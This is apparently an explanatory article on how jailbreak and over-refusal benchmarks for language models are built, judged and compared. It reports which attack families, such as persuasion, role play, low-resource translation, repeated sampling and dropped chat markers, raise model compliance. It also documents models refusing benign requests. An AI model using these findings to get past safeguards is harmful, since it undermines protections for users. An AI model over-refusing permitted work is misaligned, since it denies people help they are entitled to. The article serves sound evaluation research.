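The actual average in October 2025 was almost the same. Across 39 open-weight models, the safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 points. Every model's safe rate fell, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale. MLCommons named neither the models nor the individual attacks. The judge wrongly passed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones, so the gap is not accurate to a tenth of a point.

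A simple attack success rate counts harmful answers that the model would have given anyway. Subtracting the plain result corrects for this, but the gap has to be read alongside the starting safe rate, because a model that starts at 10% can't have a gap of more than 10 points. Requests for sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, about 6 points, but also the lowest safe rate before any attack, 59%. Hate speech started at 89% and had the largest gap, about 26 points, but after the attacks its responses were still safer than responses to requests for sexual content.

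A gap can also be negative. SORRY-Bench uses different requests and a different judging rule, but the same subtraction can be applied to its results. Mistral's safe rate would be 33% on plain requests and 47% on rewrites, a gap of −14 points that comes from encodings and languages the model couldn't handle. Goel and colleagues note that a model may score better under attack because the rewritten prompts confused it. For all but one of their attacks, at least one of the 39 models had a higher safe rate under attack than on plain requests.

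They also gave each attack the same weight, so including weak attacks reduces the gap. Suppose a list has 20 attacks, of which four lower a model's safe rate by 40 points and 16 lower it by 5. The resilience gap is

(4 × 40 + 16 × 5) ÷ 20 = 12 points

A tester who used only the four strong attacks would report 40 points. The longer list covers five times as many attacks but makes the same model look much more resilient, even though an attacker would pay little attention to the 16 weak ones. Goel and colleagues observed this dampening in their own results and warn that scores "depend critically on the choice of tactics".

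An alternative is to count a base request as broken if any attack on the list succeeds. This better represents an attacker who can try everything, but it makes the judge's errors matter much more. If a judge wrongly flags 29.7% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten safe responses to attacks on the same request. The number of broken requests also depends on the list, because adding attacks can raise this count but never lower it.

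### How MLCommons chooses its attacks

If the score depends on the list of rewrites, the choice of list needs to be justified. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) try to justify the list for version 0.7. They argue that well-known role-play attacks dominate informal collections, while less familiar methods get little attention. If the mix of attacks changes from one year to the next, a model can appear to have improved when only the attacks are different.

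The MLCommons taxonomy sorts attacks by how the prompt works on the model rather than by the harm requested. Its four families are small changes of wording, encodings and formatting tricks, open attempts to override the rules or assign the model a role, and arrangements of several parts within one prompt. Explicit rules place each prompt in exactly one category at the lowest level, which prevents double counting but leaves out combined attacks in which no single method dominates. The taxonomy also excludes attacks spread over several messages and attacks that use other languages. Five of SORRY-Bench's 20 operators are translations, so a suite could cover the whole MLCommons taxonomy and still miss a quarter of SORRY-Bench's list.

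MLCommons (2026) describes version 0.7 as groundwork and published no benchmark results with it. Maple and colleagues explain that they hadn't yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each family of attacks. The judge may be less accurate on one family than its average error rate suggests, so a high failure count for that family might come from the judge's errors rather than the model's.

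*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, is the first complete run of the method. By its own account, it adds human labelling and calibration of the judge, and calculates a resilience gap for each system and each hazard category. It takes its plain results from a newer version of AILuminate and chooses attacks using the new taxonomy, so the 19.8 points from 2025 aren't a baseline for it. Its attacks are widely known, so a small gap would mean that a system resists familiar techniques.

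MLCommons has two aims that can conflict. Maple and colleagues want balanced coverage of the different mechanisms, while Goel and colleagues want the attacks to represent how people would attack systems in practice. If nine out of ten real attackers use role play, a balanced list gives the other methods far more weight than they have in practice. A list that follows frequency reveals little about a rare method that works. The balanced list is better for diagnosing which defences are weak, and the frequency-based list is better for estimating how often a deployed system will fail. Reporting each family of attacks separately avoids the choice, as long as readers don't average the results.

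### Predicting results for a rewrite left off the list

Results in tested cells help predict results in untested cells of the same grid. Stanford's AIMS lab fitted its Rasch model to 80% of the SORRY-Bench cells in its sample and used it to predict the other 20%. If one correct and one incorrect response are drawn at random from the withheld cells, there is an 88% chance that the fitted model gave the correct one the higher probability. This is good evidence that testers don't need to fill every cell. But the lab split the data by cell, so the same styles could appear in both parts, and predicting results for a new style of rewriting is harder.

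The changes that Xie and colleagues published for each operator allow a rough version of that test. One can predict the effect of each of the five persuasion techniques on a model by averaging the effects of the other four on the same model. Across all eight models and five techniques, these predictions are off by about 7 percentage points on average and never by more than 20. That is accurate enough to be useful, since persuasion often raised compliance by 40 to 60 points.

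A tester who had never thought of persuasion and used only the other 15 operators would cover 75% of the full list. For each model, the tester would naturally guess that an untried operator has the average effect of those 15. For persuasion, that guess would be too low on all eight models, by 27 to 57 points and by 43 on average. For GPT-4o, the tester would have expected a compliance rate of about 32%, but the true rate was 90%. Even without the encodings, which most models couldn't read, the guess would be too low by 33 points on average.

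Failures in this data grouped more by family than by operator. Trying one persuasion technique would have revealed more about the other four than trying 15 operators from the rest of the list did. A tester with a limited budget would do better to try at least one operator from every family than to complete three families and skip the fourth, even though the second plan produces a much higher coverage figure.

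The families on a tester's list don't always group operators with similar effects. SORRY-Bench puts all five languages in one family, but Chinese and French affected compliance very differently from the other three. They raised Gemma's compliance by 13 and 8 points, while Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi raised it by 55 to 60. For Mistral, Chinese and French raised compliance slightly and the other three lowered it by 28 to 58 points. How common a language is in training data probably matters more than whether the request is translated. Effects also varied among the four encodings, two of which raised GPT-4o's compliance and two of which lowered it. A tester can find such differences only by trying several operators in a family.

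This check uses only eight older models, and because it averages over 440 requests, it can't predict which requests will fail. The five persuasion techniques also closely resemble one another, and attackers may invent techniques unlike any on the list.

There is less evidence about syntactic contexts. Xie and colleagues wrote every base request as a command, and one of their 20 operators rephrased it as a question. Six of the eight models complied less often with questions than with commands. The difference was 8 to 13 points for Vicuna, OpenChat and Mistral, so a suite of only commands would have overstated how often these three comply with questions. For the other five models it was at most 2 points, or about nine responses out of 440, which could easily be chance because responses vary between runs.

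SORRY-Bench also doesn't combine the question form with its other operators. It has translated commands and untranslated questions but no translated questions, so it can't be used to test whether the effects of translation and the question form add up. It doesn't treat code comments or other document forms as a separate dimension either. The MLCommons taxonomy includes structured data formats such as JSON but places them in the encoding family. Two testers could therefore classify the same prompt differently, one as a new operator and the other as a familiar operator in a new context, and they would then calculate different coverage figures.

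Xie and colleagues also tested a change that isn't among their 20 operators. They left out the special markers that chat models expect around each user's message, which software normally adds automatically. Although the wording of the requests stayed the same, compliance rose by 7 to 30 percentage points in Llama 2 and Gemma models, while it hardly changed in Llama 3 models. For the affected models, leaving out the markers mattered about as much as many of the listed style changes, and a suite that used all 20 operators with the markers in place would have missed this effect.

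## Tests that pair harmful requests with harmless ones

A model that refused every message would get a perfect score on SORRY-Bench, or on any other test made up entirely of disallowed requests. Its attack success rate would be zero even if the test had 100% coverage, yet the model would be useless. Testers can catch this by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one and checking that the model refuses the first and answers the second.

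### How pairs separate two models

Suppose two models each refuse 96 of 100 harmful requests. The tester then writes a harmless counterpart for each request. Model A refuses 90 of the counterparts and model B refuses 5.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | J | Pairs with both responses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.06 | 6 to 10 |
| B | 96 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.91 | 91 to 95 |

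Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is here the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. When each harmful request is paired with one harmless request, a positive J is also the minimum share of pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

When tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones, coverage can be measured in pairs of cells instead of single cells. If each request in the earlier grid of 1,000 cells gets a harmless counterpart and the tester rewrites both in the same way, there are 1,000 pairs. The original 300 tests cover none of these pairs because they include only harmful requests. The tester could instead use 300 tests to run 150 complete pairs, which would raise pair coverage to 15% but lower coverage of the harmful cells from 30%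 to 15%.

Both the harmful and the harmless request are worth rewriting in the unusual format, because a model may refuse the format regardless of the content. If a model refuses every request written in a code comment, its perfect score on the harmful ones isn't evidence that it recognizes harm.

A developer's policy lists the disallowed topics, but there is no natural list of harmless requests to test. Nearly everything else people ask for is harmless, and models answer most of it without trouble. Testers therefore list the ways a harmless request can resemble a harmful one.

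### XSTest and its ten kinds of resemblance

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 25 safe questions for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning, and others ask about violence in a video game, a historical event or a fictional character's private details. They then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe contrasts. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) became one about killing a person.

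They labelled the responses by hand. The table counts partial refusals as refusals, including responses that first refuse and then answer.

| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 100% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 96.5% | 18.8% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 36% | 1.6% |

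The first three rows show nearly the same results on unsafe questions but very different results on safe ones. Removing Llama 2's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) halved its refusals of safe questions without leading it to fully answer any unsafe ones. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral prevented most of its unsafe answers but also made it refuse more safe questions.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the mistakes mainly to lexical overfitting, a reliance on alarming words like the one Kim and Kim described. The mistakes were also concentrated in certain kinds of question. Llama 2 with its original prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games and sports, but only three of the 25 about public figures and institutions. GPT-4 fully refused 16 safe questions, and 13 of those were about fictional characters' private details. Without that kind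 of question, GPT-4's full-refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions would have been 1.3% instead of 6.4%. Gaps in coverage can therefore distort results for harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

Röttger and colleagues caution that XSTest has "negative predictive power", meaning that failing a type of question demonstrates a weakness, but passing doesn't establish a general strength. Their questions are also short, in English and limited to one message. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal suites as close to saturated for the newer models it tested. Starting from 7,664 prompts in public refusal benchmarks, it identified between 9 and 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with.

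### Choosing and checking the harmless request

The over-refusal rate depends heavily on how the tester words the harmless prompts, but a coverage table would count these different wordings the same way. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes adding 200 generated pairs to an existing set of 100. Models almost never refused harmless prompts that stated a protective purpose, such as explaining security measures. The paper therefore used ambiguous, educational or narrative wording that shared sensitive keywords with the harmful prompt, and the over-refusal rate was about 18% to 20%.

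Pairs can also differ in what their two prompts share. XSTest often keeps the alarming word and changes what it refers to. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes pairs that keep a named event or institution but change the task, so one prompt asks for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy or persuasion. A model that reacts only to the topic will get one of the two wrong. The paper also builds a grid of alarming terms and innocent contexts, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry, which gives testers a countable list of harmless cases.

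The prompts labeled harmless also have to be harmless. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to assess samples from several test sets, including the hard subset of OR-Bench, whose prompts are supposed to look harmful but be safe. The volunteers judged about half of the sampled OR-Bench prompts harmful, so by their standard a model would have been right to refuse those. Some cases have no clear answer, such as a request for help making a replica university degree as a prop. The volunteers split evenly on that request because the replica could also be used for fraud.

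*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses 176 perturbation strategies to test whether models decline questions that the supplied documents can't answer. It doesn't concern harmful requests, but its method of checking generated prompts would suit paired tests. Several models each generate altered versions of a question, and a version is kept only if all of them approve it. The models needed to check one another because, on one of the paper's two benchmarks, they approved on average 91% of their own versions and 82% of other models' versions. A human expert later accepted 93% of a sample from that benchmark and 88% of a sample from the other.

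A filter that requires unanimity can leave gaps in coverage. All the models had the most trouble generating ambiguous questions and questions with missing information. The benchmark that uses several documents per question had fewer items in the categories that were harder to generate. A similar filter on paired requests would probably discard many of the borderline cases that testers most need.

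### Searching for over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues built ORFuzz to find harmless requests that a particular model refuses. It repeatedly selects requests that have worked before, alters them and tries the results on the model. They sort the starting requests, or seeds, into eight safety categories, such as hate speech and data privacy. ORFuzz then selects categories and seeds using the score

r ÷ n + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

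where r is the total reward an option has earned, n is the number of times ORFuzz has tried it and t is the number of selections so far. The first term favours options that have worked, and the second favours options that ORFuzz has seldom tried. After 50 selections, a category with a total reward of 20 from 25 tries scores 1.36, while one with a reward of 2 from four tries scores 1.90. ORFuzz would choose the second, even though its average reward is lower.

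The mutation operators, which Zhang and colleagues call mutators, fall into three families:

- General mutators shorten, expand, rephrase or partly translate a request, combine two requests, or write a new one in a similar style.
- Sensitive-word mutators insert an alarming word or substitute one, for example by changing "end" a process to "kill" it.
- Scenario and task mutators change the setting or what the user wants done.

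Unlike the mutators in a harmful-request test, some of these mutators can change what the request asks for, as long as the result is harmless. A language model also rewrites the mutators' instructions and keeps the version that works best. A judge model trained on labels from volunteers sets the reward, which rises with the estimated chance of a safety refusal and falls with the estimated chance that the request is harmful.

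Zhang and colleagues used ORFuzz to generate 450 requests for each of five small models. On average, 6.98% were harmless requests that the model refused, with rates from 1.33% for Phi-3.5 to 16% for Llama 3.1. Their reproduction of OR-Bench's generation method averaged 1.91%. ORFuzz's average fell to 4.36% when they replaced its category-based selection with random choice, and to 3.16% when they kept the mutators' instructions constant. Yet every version of ORFuzz found over-refusals in all eight categories, so category coverage was the same even for versions whose discovery rates differed by more than a factor of two.

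### Why a set of failures can't give a rate

Zhang and colleagues then collected the requests that triggered over-refusal in at least three of the five models. The final version of *ORFuzz* (2025) reports 1,786 such requests and an average over-refusal rate of 57.37% across 14 models.

The 14 models include the five used to select the requests. If those five responded as they had before, their average failure rate was at least 60%, because each request in the set had failed on at least three of them. The other nine would then have averaged between about 34% and 56%. This is good evidence that the failures carry over to other models, though several of the nine belong to the same families as the original five.

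It isn't evidence that users meet a refusal in more than half of their harmless conversations. Suppose users send a model a million harmless requests and it refuses 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.1%. A tester who made a benchmark of those 1,000 would measure an over-refusal rate of 100%. If retraining then fixed half of them and broke nothing else, the benchmark rate would fall to 50% and the users' rate to 0.05%. The benchmark would track the repair well, but the users' rate is

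Σ (share of harmless requests that are of kind i × refusal rate for kind i)

and a set selected for failures contains no information about the shares. The 6.98% has the same limit, because it describes what a search produced.

Such figures can differ widely, as reports on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 show. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to a less capable model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures can both be accurate if few sessions involve those subjects. Vals AI's figure would be more informative for a biologist choosing a model, though most other users would learn more from Anthropic's.

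### Biology prompts matched by risk

The second benchmark with the name RefusalBench does concern harm. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. Each bundle sets the same kind of protein-research task for three targets. The benign target is a human protein, the borderline one comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use one is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Public databases and fixed rules determine the tier. Because every task appears once in each tier, a difference in refusal between tiers can't come from one tier having more alarming tasks. (The match isn't perfect. In a bundle that the researchers print, the benign and dual-use prompts also name different software.)

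They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models, and separately tested 15 clearly harmful prompts with no legitimate purpose. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models. The first J compares dual-use prompts with benign ones, and the second compares clearly harmful prompts with benign ones.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Clearly harmful | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
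|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi and Grok both refused every clearly harmful prompt, but Kimi also refused nearly every benign one. The raw refusal rate ranks Kimi first of the 19 models and Grok seventh, while the first J ranks Grok first. The raw rate misranks them because it counts refusing a benign prompt the same as refusing a dual-use one. About nine-tenths of the rise in the raw rate from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 came from benign prompts. None came from dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

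J also depends on a judgement about which prompts a model ought to refuse. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so a laboratory working on a treatment could reasonably call those refusals mistakes. Gemini scores poorly if it should refuse them and very well if only the clearly harmful prompts count. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use comparison because it is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. Gemini also partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts, and a refusal rate doesn't distinguish those responses from full answers.

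J also weights the two kinds of error equally. Grok failed to refuse 18.3% of dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.6 refused all of them but also refused 30.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts than Grok did. If a missed refusal is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false one, Opus 4.6 scores better than Grok. Many developers would set the ratio far higher for hazardous biology. But Opus 4.7 does not score better than Opus 4.6 under any weighting of these two tiers, so the evidence that Opus 4.7's extra refusals made it worse is stronger than the evidence that Grok was the best model.

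The average over benign prompts also hides large differences between tasks. The four Anthropic models together refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing enzymes. A harmless set with only structure prediction prompts would have made these models look well calibrated.

Nearly all of the Anthropic models' refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of standard templates, and attribute the results to Anthropic's whole service rather than to the models alone. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* separates the model's refusals from those of the rest of the service for the newer Claude Opus 5. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal.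 Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on benign requests. The results needn't conflict, because the hard subset consists of prompts that several earlier models refused, and volunteers in the ORFuzz study judged about half of the prompts sampled from it to be harmful.

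## Studies of how success is judged and compared

Changing the judge or the number of tries in a refusal test can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points and sometimes reverses a ranking.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The claim that the new treatment is better applies to future patients as well as those in the trial, and these figures would not support it if the 65% were actually a two-year survival rate.

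An attack success rate is also an estimate of something beyond the test. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability has no definite value until the tester specifies three things:

- the success criteria, which determine what responses count as disallowed
- the distribution of goals, meaning which base requests attackers make and how often
- the conditions of attack, such as the number of tries and the attacker's access to the model.

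Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its probability. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Confidence intervals don't show that either condition holds, because they describe only the variation between samples.

A precise criterion can still be a bad one. For example, a tester could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful and measure this perfectly, but learn nothing about safety. The raw refusal rate that ranked Kimi above Grok in the biology tests is a less extreme example.

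The base requests can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large jailbreak study, ten for each of 16 policy categories. That study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities. But Chouldechova and colleagues found only one of the ten political requests where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, often because the request asked whether the model could do something rather than telling it to. A coverage table would show all ten as tested.

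### One try and many tries

If a model complies with a request with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 1% and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A one-try rate of 1% and a best-of-100 rate of 63% can therefore describe the same attack on the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attack methods different numbers of tries. A method that varies the model's settings had 89% success on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an automated search that adds a string of characters to the request. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is about 98%.

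To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries, they drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, using two Llama 2 models. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every setting, with exceptions only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel out in the one-try average, but the small chances add up over 49 tries.

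This is also why the formula doesn't work on an average. Suppose that one model complies with each of 100 requests 1% of the time, and another always complies with one of them and never with the other 99. Both have a one-try rate of 1%. After 100 tries per request, the first model's expected rate is 63% and the second's is still 1%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, saw a ranking change for a similar reason. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, the one with the lower one-try rate had the higher success rate by the 15th try.

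Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply even if the wording never changes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the large jailbreak study to Llama 2 unmodified, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical. Still, a tester who tries a mutation operator 50 times on a request has to send the plain request 50 times too before crediting the operator with the successes.

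In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each, again on Llama 2, at an ordinary temperature. The success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% by their own informal reading. Repetition did get past many refusals, but the most lenient judge made the effect look twice as large.

They also changed the number of tries for two attacks on another model, Vicuna. At first, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. When each could produce at most five responses per request, the rephrasing attack succeeded on 16% and the fictional-scenario attack on 66%. The new limit also reduced the rephrasing attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

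*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends deciding before the test which numbers of tries to report, then giving the success rate at each. It adds that the curve of success rate against number of tries differs between near-copies of one prompt, independently drawn variants and adaptive attacks. The curve therefore depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

### Eight judges on the same responses

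Researchers often don't say what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or used an existing model to decide what was harmful.

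Wan and colleagues then ran eight automatic judges from those papers on the same set of responses. They used 520 requests, two attacks and two models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which gave 2,080 responses. The first attack was the search for added characters described above, and the second altered the model's internal activity to suppress refusal. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses to the first attack by hand and found 48 successes.

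The table shows results for that attack with five of the eight judges. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of flagged responses that the human labels confirm.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 60% |
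| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, harm score from 1 to 5 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 83% |

The human labels showed little difference between the models, and six of the eight judges scored them within a point of each other. The other two gave larger differences in opposite directions. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to judge responses for a jailbreak benchmark, made Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed 14 of Llama 3's successful responses to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation tool, which processed the response without the request, made Llama 3 look less safe because it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the moderation tool's difference was statistically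 significant.

The judges also define success differently. When a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, a search for refusal phrases counts the answer as a success because the model didn't refuse, while a judge that scores the text's potential for harm may not. For the judge that scores harm from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff to count only the top score lowered the overall success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

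The responses came from two old models, and one annotator labelled them. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but they split on 39 of the 48 that the annotator labelled as successes. When successes are rare, judges can disagree on most of them even if they agree on nearly all responses.

Nguyen and colleagues found much larger gaps between judges for an attack that translates requests into little-used languages. Across three models, the attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. It ranked first of eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the 96.0% figure is clearly far too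 high. The 2.7% figure may be too low, because nobody had validated the third judge for this task.

### How many reported successes are real

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks it flags by mistake. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, put these at roughly 0.9 and 0.3 for the simple pattern-matching judges that many testing tools include. They then assume that 5% of attacks really succeed. With 1,000 attempts, the calculation is:

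- 50 attacks succeed, and the judge flags 45 of them.
- 950 attacks fail, and the judge flags 285 of them.
- The judge flags 330 in total, of which 45 are real, or about 14%.

The tester would report a success rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%. These figures are illustrative, but real tests have produced even worse results. In a study by Moshood and colleagues, judge models flagged 312 cases, and reviewers upheld only 19 of them.

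The problem grows as models become safer. If only 1% of attacks succeed, the same judge flags 9 real successes and 297 false ones, so 3% of its flags are correct. Even when a judge has a low false-positive rate, most of its flags can be wrong if it misses most real successes. In the test by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged only 4.5% of failed attacks, yet 78% of its flags were wrong.

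Repeated attempts at the same request make a false positive more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate has a 39.5% chance of marking at least one of 50 failed attempts as successful, if its errors are independent.

A second judge can check what the first one flags. Noumi and colleagues give the second judge a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It keeps about 38 of the 45 real successes and 28 or 29 of the 285 false flags, so 57% of the remaining flags are correct. But the two judges together miss 12 of the 50 real successes, while the first alone misses five.

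That calculation assumes that the two judges make independent errors, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt. In that study, people labeled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged, drawn from four models under several attacks, and considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample. One of them was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% when the other three were all wrong, so the judges shared many of their mistakes.

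The sample leaves out the easy refusals that the first judge identified, so it makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. It is still a fair test of a second judge, which checks the responses that the first one flagged. In one comparison, an attack that makes many randomly altered attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

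### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the reported rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which amounts to

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example above, this is (0.33 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05, which recovers the true 5%. But the result is very sensitive to the error rates. If the tester believes the false-positive rate is 0.28 instead of 0.30, the formula gives 8%, and at 0.32 it gives less than 2%. The denominator is the judge's Youden's J, and the smaller it is, the more it magnifies such mistakes.

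Testers estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of responses. Reusing one model's estimates for another saves work but can be badly misleading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that graded answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Comparing the two models' biology scores using a single set of error rates could favour the wrong model with high confidence. These questions had known answers, and judging harm is unlikely to be easier.

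Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make equal attack success rates look different. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures would result, for example, if the judge caught 76% of real successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures on the first system, and caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second.

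### What a coverage table inherits

A judge's mistakes don't affect the coverage figure, but they change the results recorded for the covered cells. In the earlier example of 300 tests on a grid of 1,000 cells, with a true success rate of 5%, the pattern-matching judge would mark about 99 cells as failures, of which 13 or 14 would be real. It would also miss one or two real failures. Correcting the overall rate wouldn't show which 85 or so cells were wrongly marked.

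An overall success rate can be accurate even when individual cells contain errors. The GPT-4o judge that scored harm from 1 to 5 flagged 48 responses, as many as the human labels did, but 16 of its flags were false alarms and it missed 16 real successes. A developer who used those flags to decide what to repair would spend a third of the work on false alarms and miss a third of the real successes.

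The mistakes can also cluster in one part of the table. If an evaluator judges replies to translated requests by searching for refusal phrases, the translation cells will look like the model's worst weakness even if most of the replies contain no harmful content, and a developer who retrained the model on those cells would be fixing the wrong problem.

Some responses can't be judged because the call failed, the provider blocked the reply or the text broke off. Noumi and colleagues report that testing tools often record these as failed attacks. They expect this to hide successful attacks, since a provider is more likely to block a reply when the attack is working. The tester should record the affected cells as untested, as with encodings that a model can't read.

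Averaging all cells with equal weight, as MLCommons did with its attacks, also assumes that attackers choose cells at random. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested an encoding attack on Mistral 7B with six versions of the encoding and six different numbers of worked examples. They tried each of the 36 combinations on 100 requests, covering the whole grid. The success rate was 81% for the best combination and 15.9% on average, and for every request at least one combination succeeded.

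All three figures come from the same responses. The average is low because 30 of the 36 cells average only 6%, while the other six average 66%. Those six use a version that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request is still readable. Mistral probably couldn't follow most of the real encodings, as in SORRY-Bench. If nine in ten attackers chose the readable version, the expected rate would be about 60% instead of 15.9%. Nobody measured what attackers choose, so the grid alone isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the risk in use.

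Evaluators could report only the best combination, on the grounds that a capable attacker will find it. Maple and colleagues accept that this figure is useful but note that it omits 19 requests that succeeded only with other combinations. Attackers who can try every combination would succeed on all 100 requests, although they would need up to 36 tries per request.

Cells are also hard to compare across topics. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers rarely check whether it is equally hard to get a model to answer requests in different risk areas. A model may fail more often in the crime cells than in the hate speech cells only because the crime requests were milder. Samples of real user requests would support a narrower comparison of how often a deployed system fails on each topic.

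### Comparing versions under a fixed protocol

A developer can reasonably reply that a flawed measure is still useful for tracking change. If each new version of a model faces the same requests, operators, number of tries and judge, many of the errors stay the same. With constant error rates,

reported change = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true change

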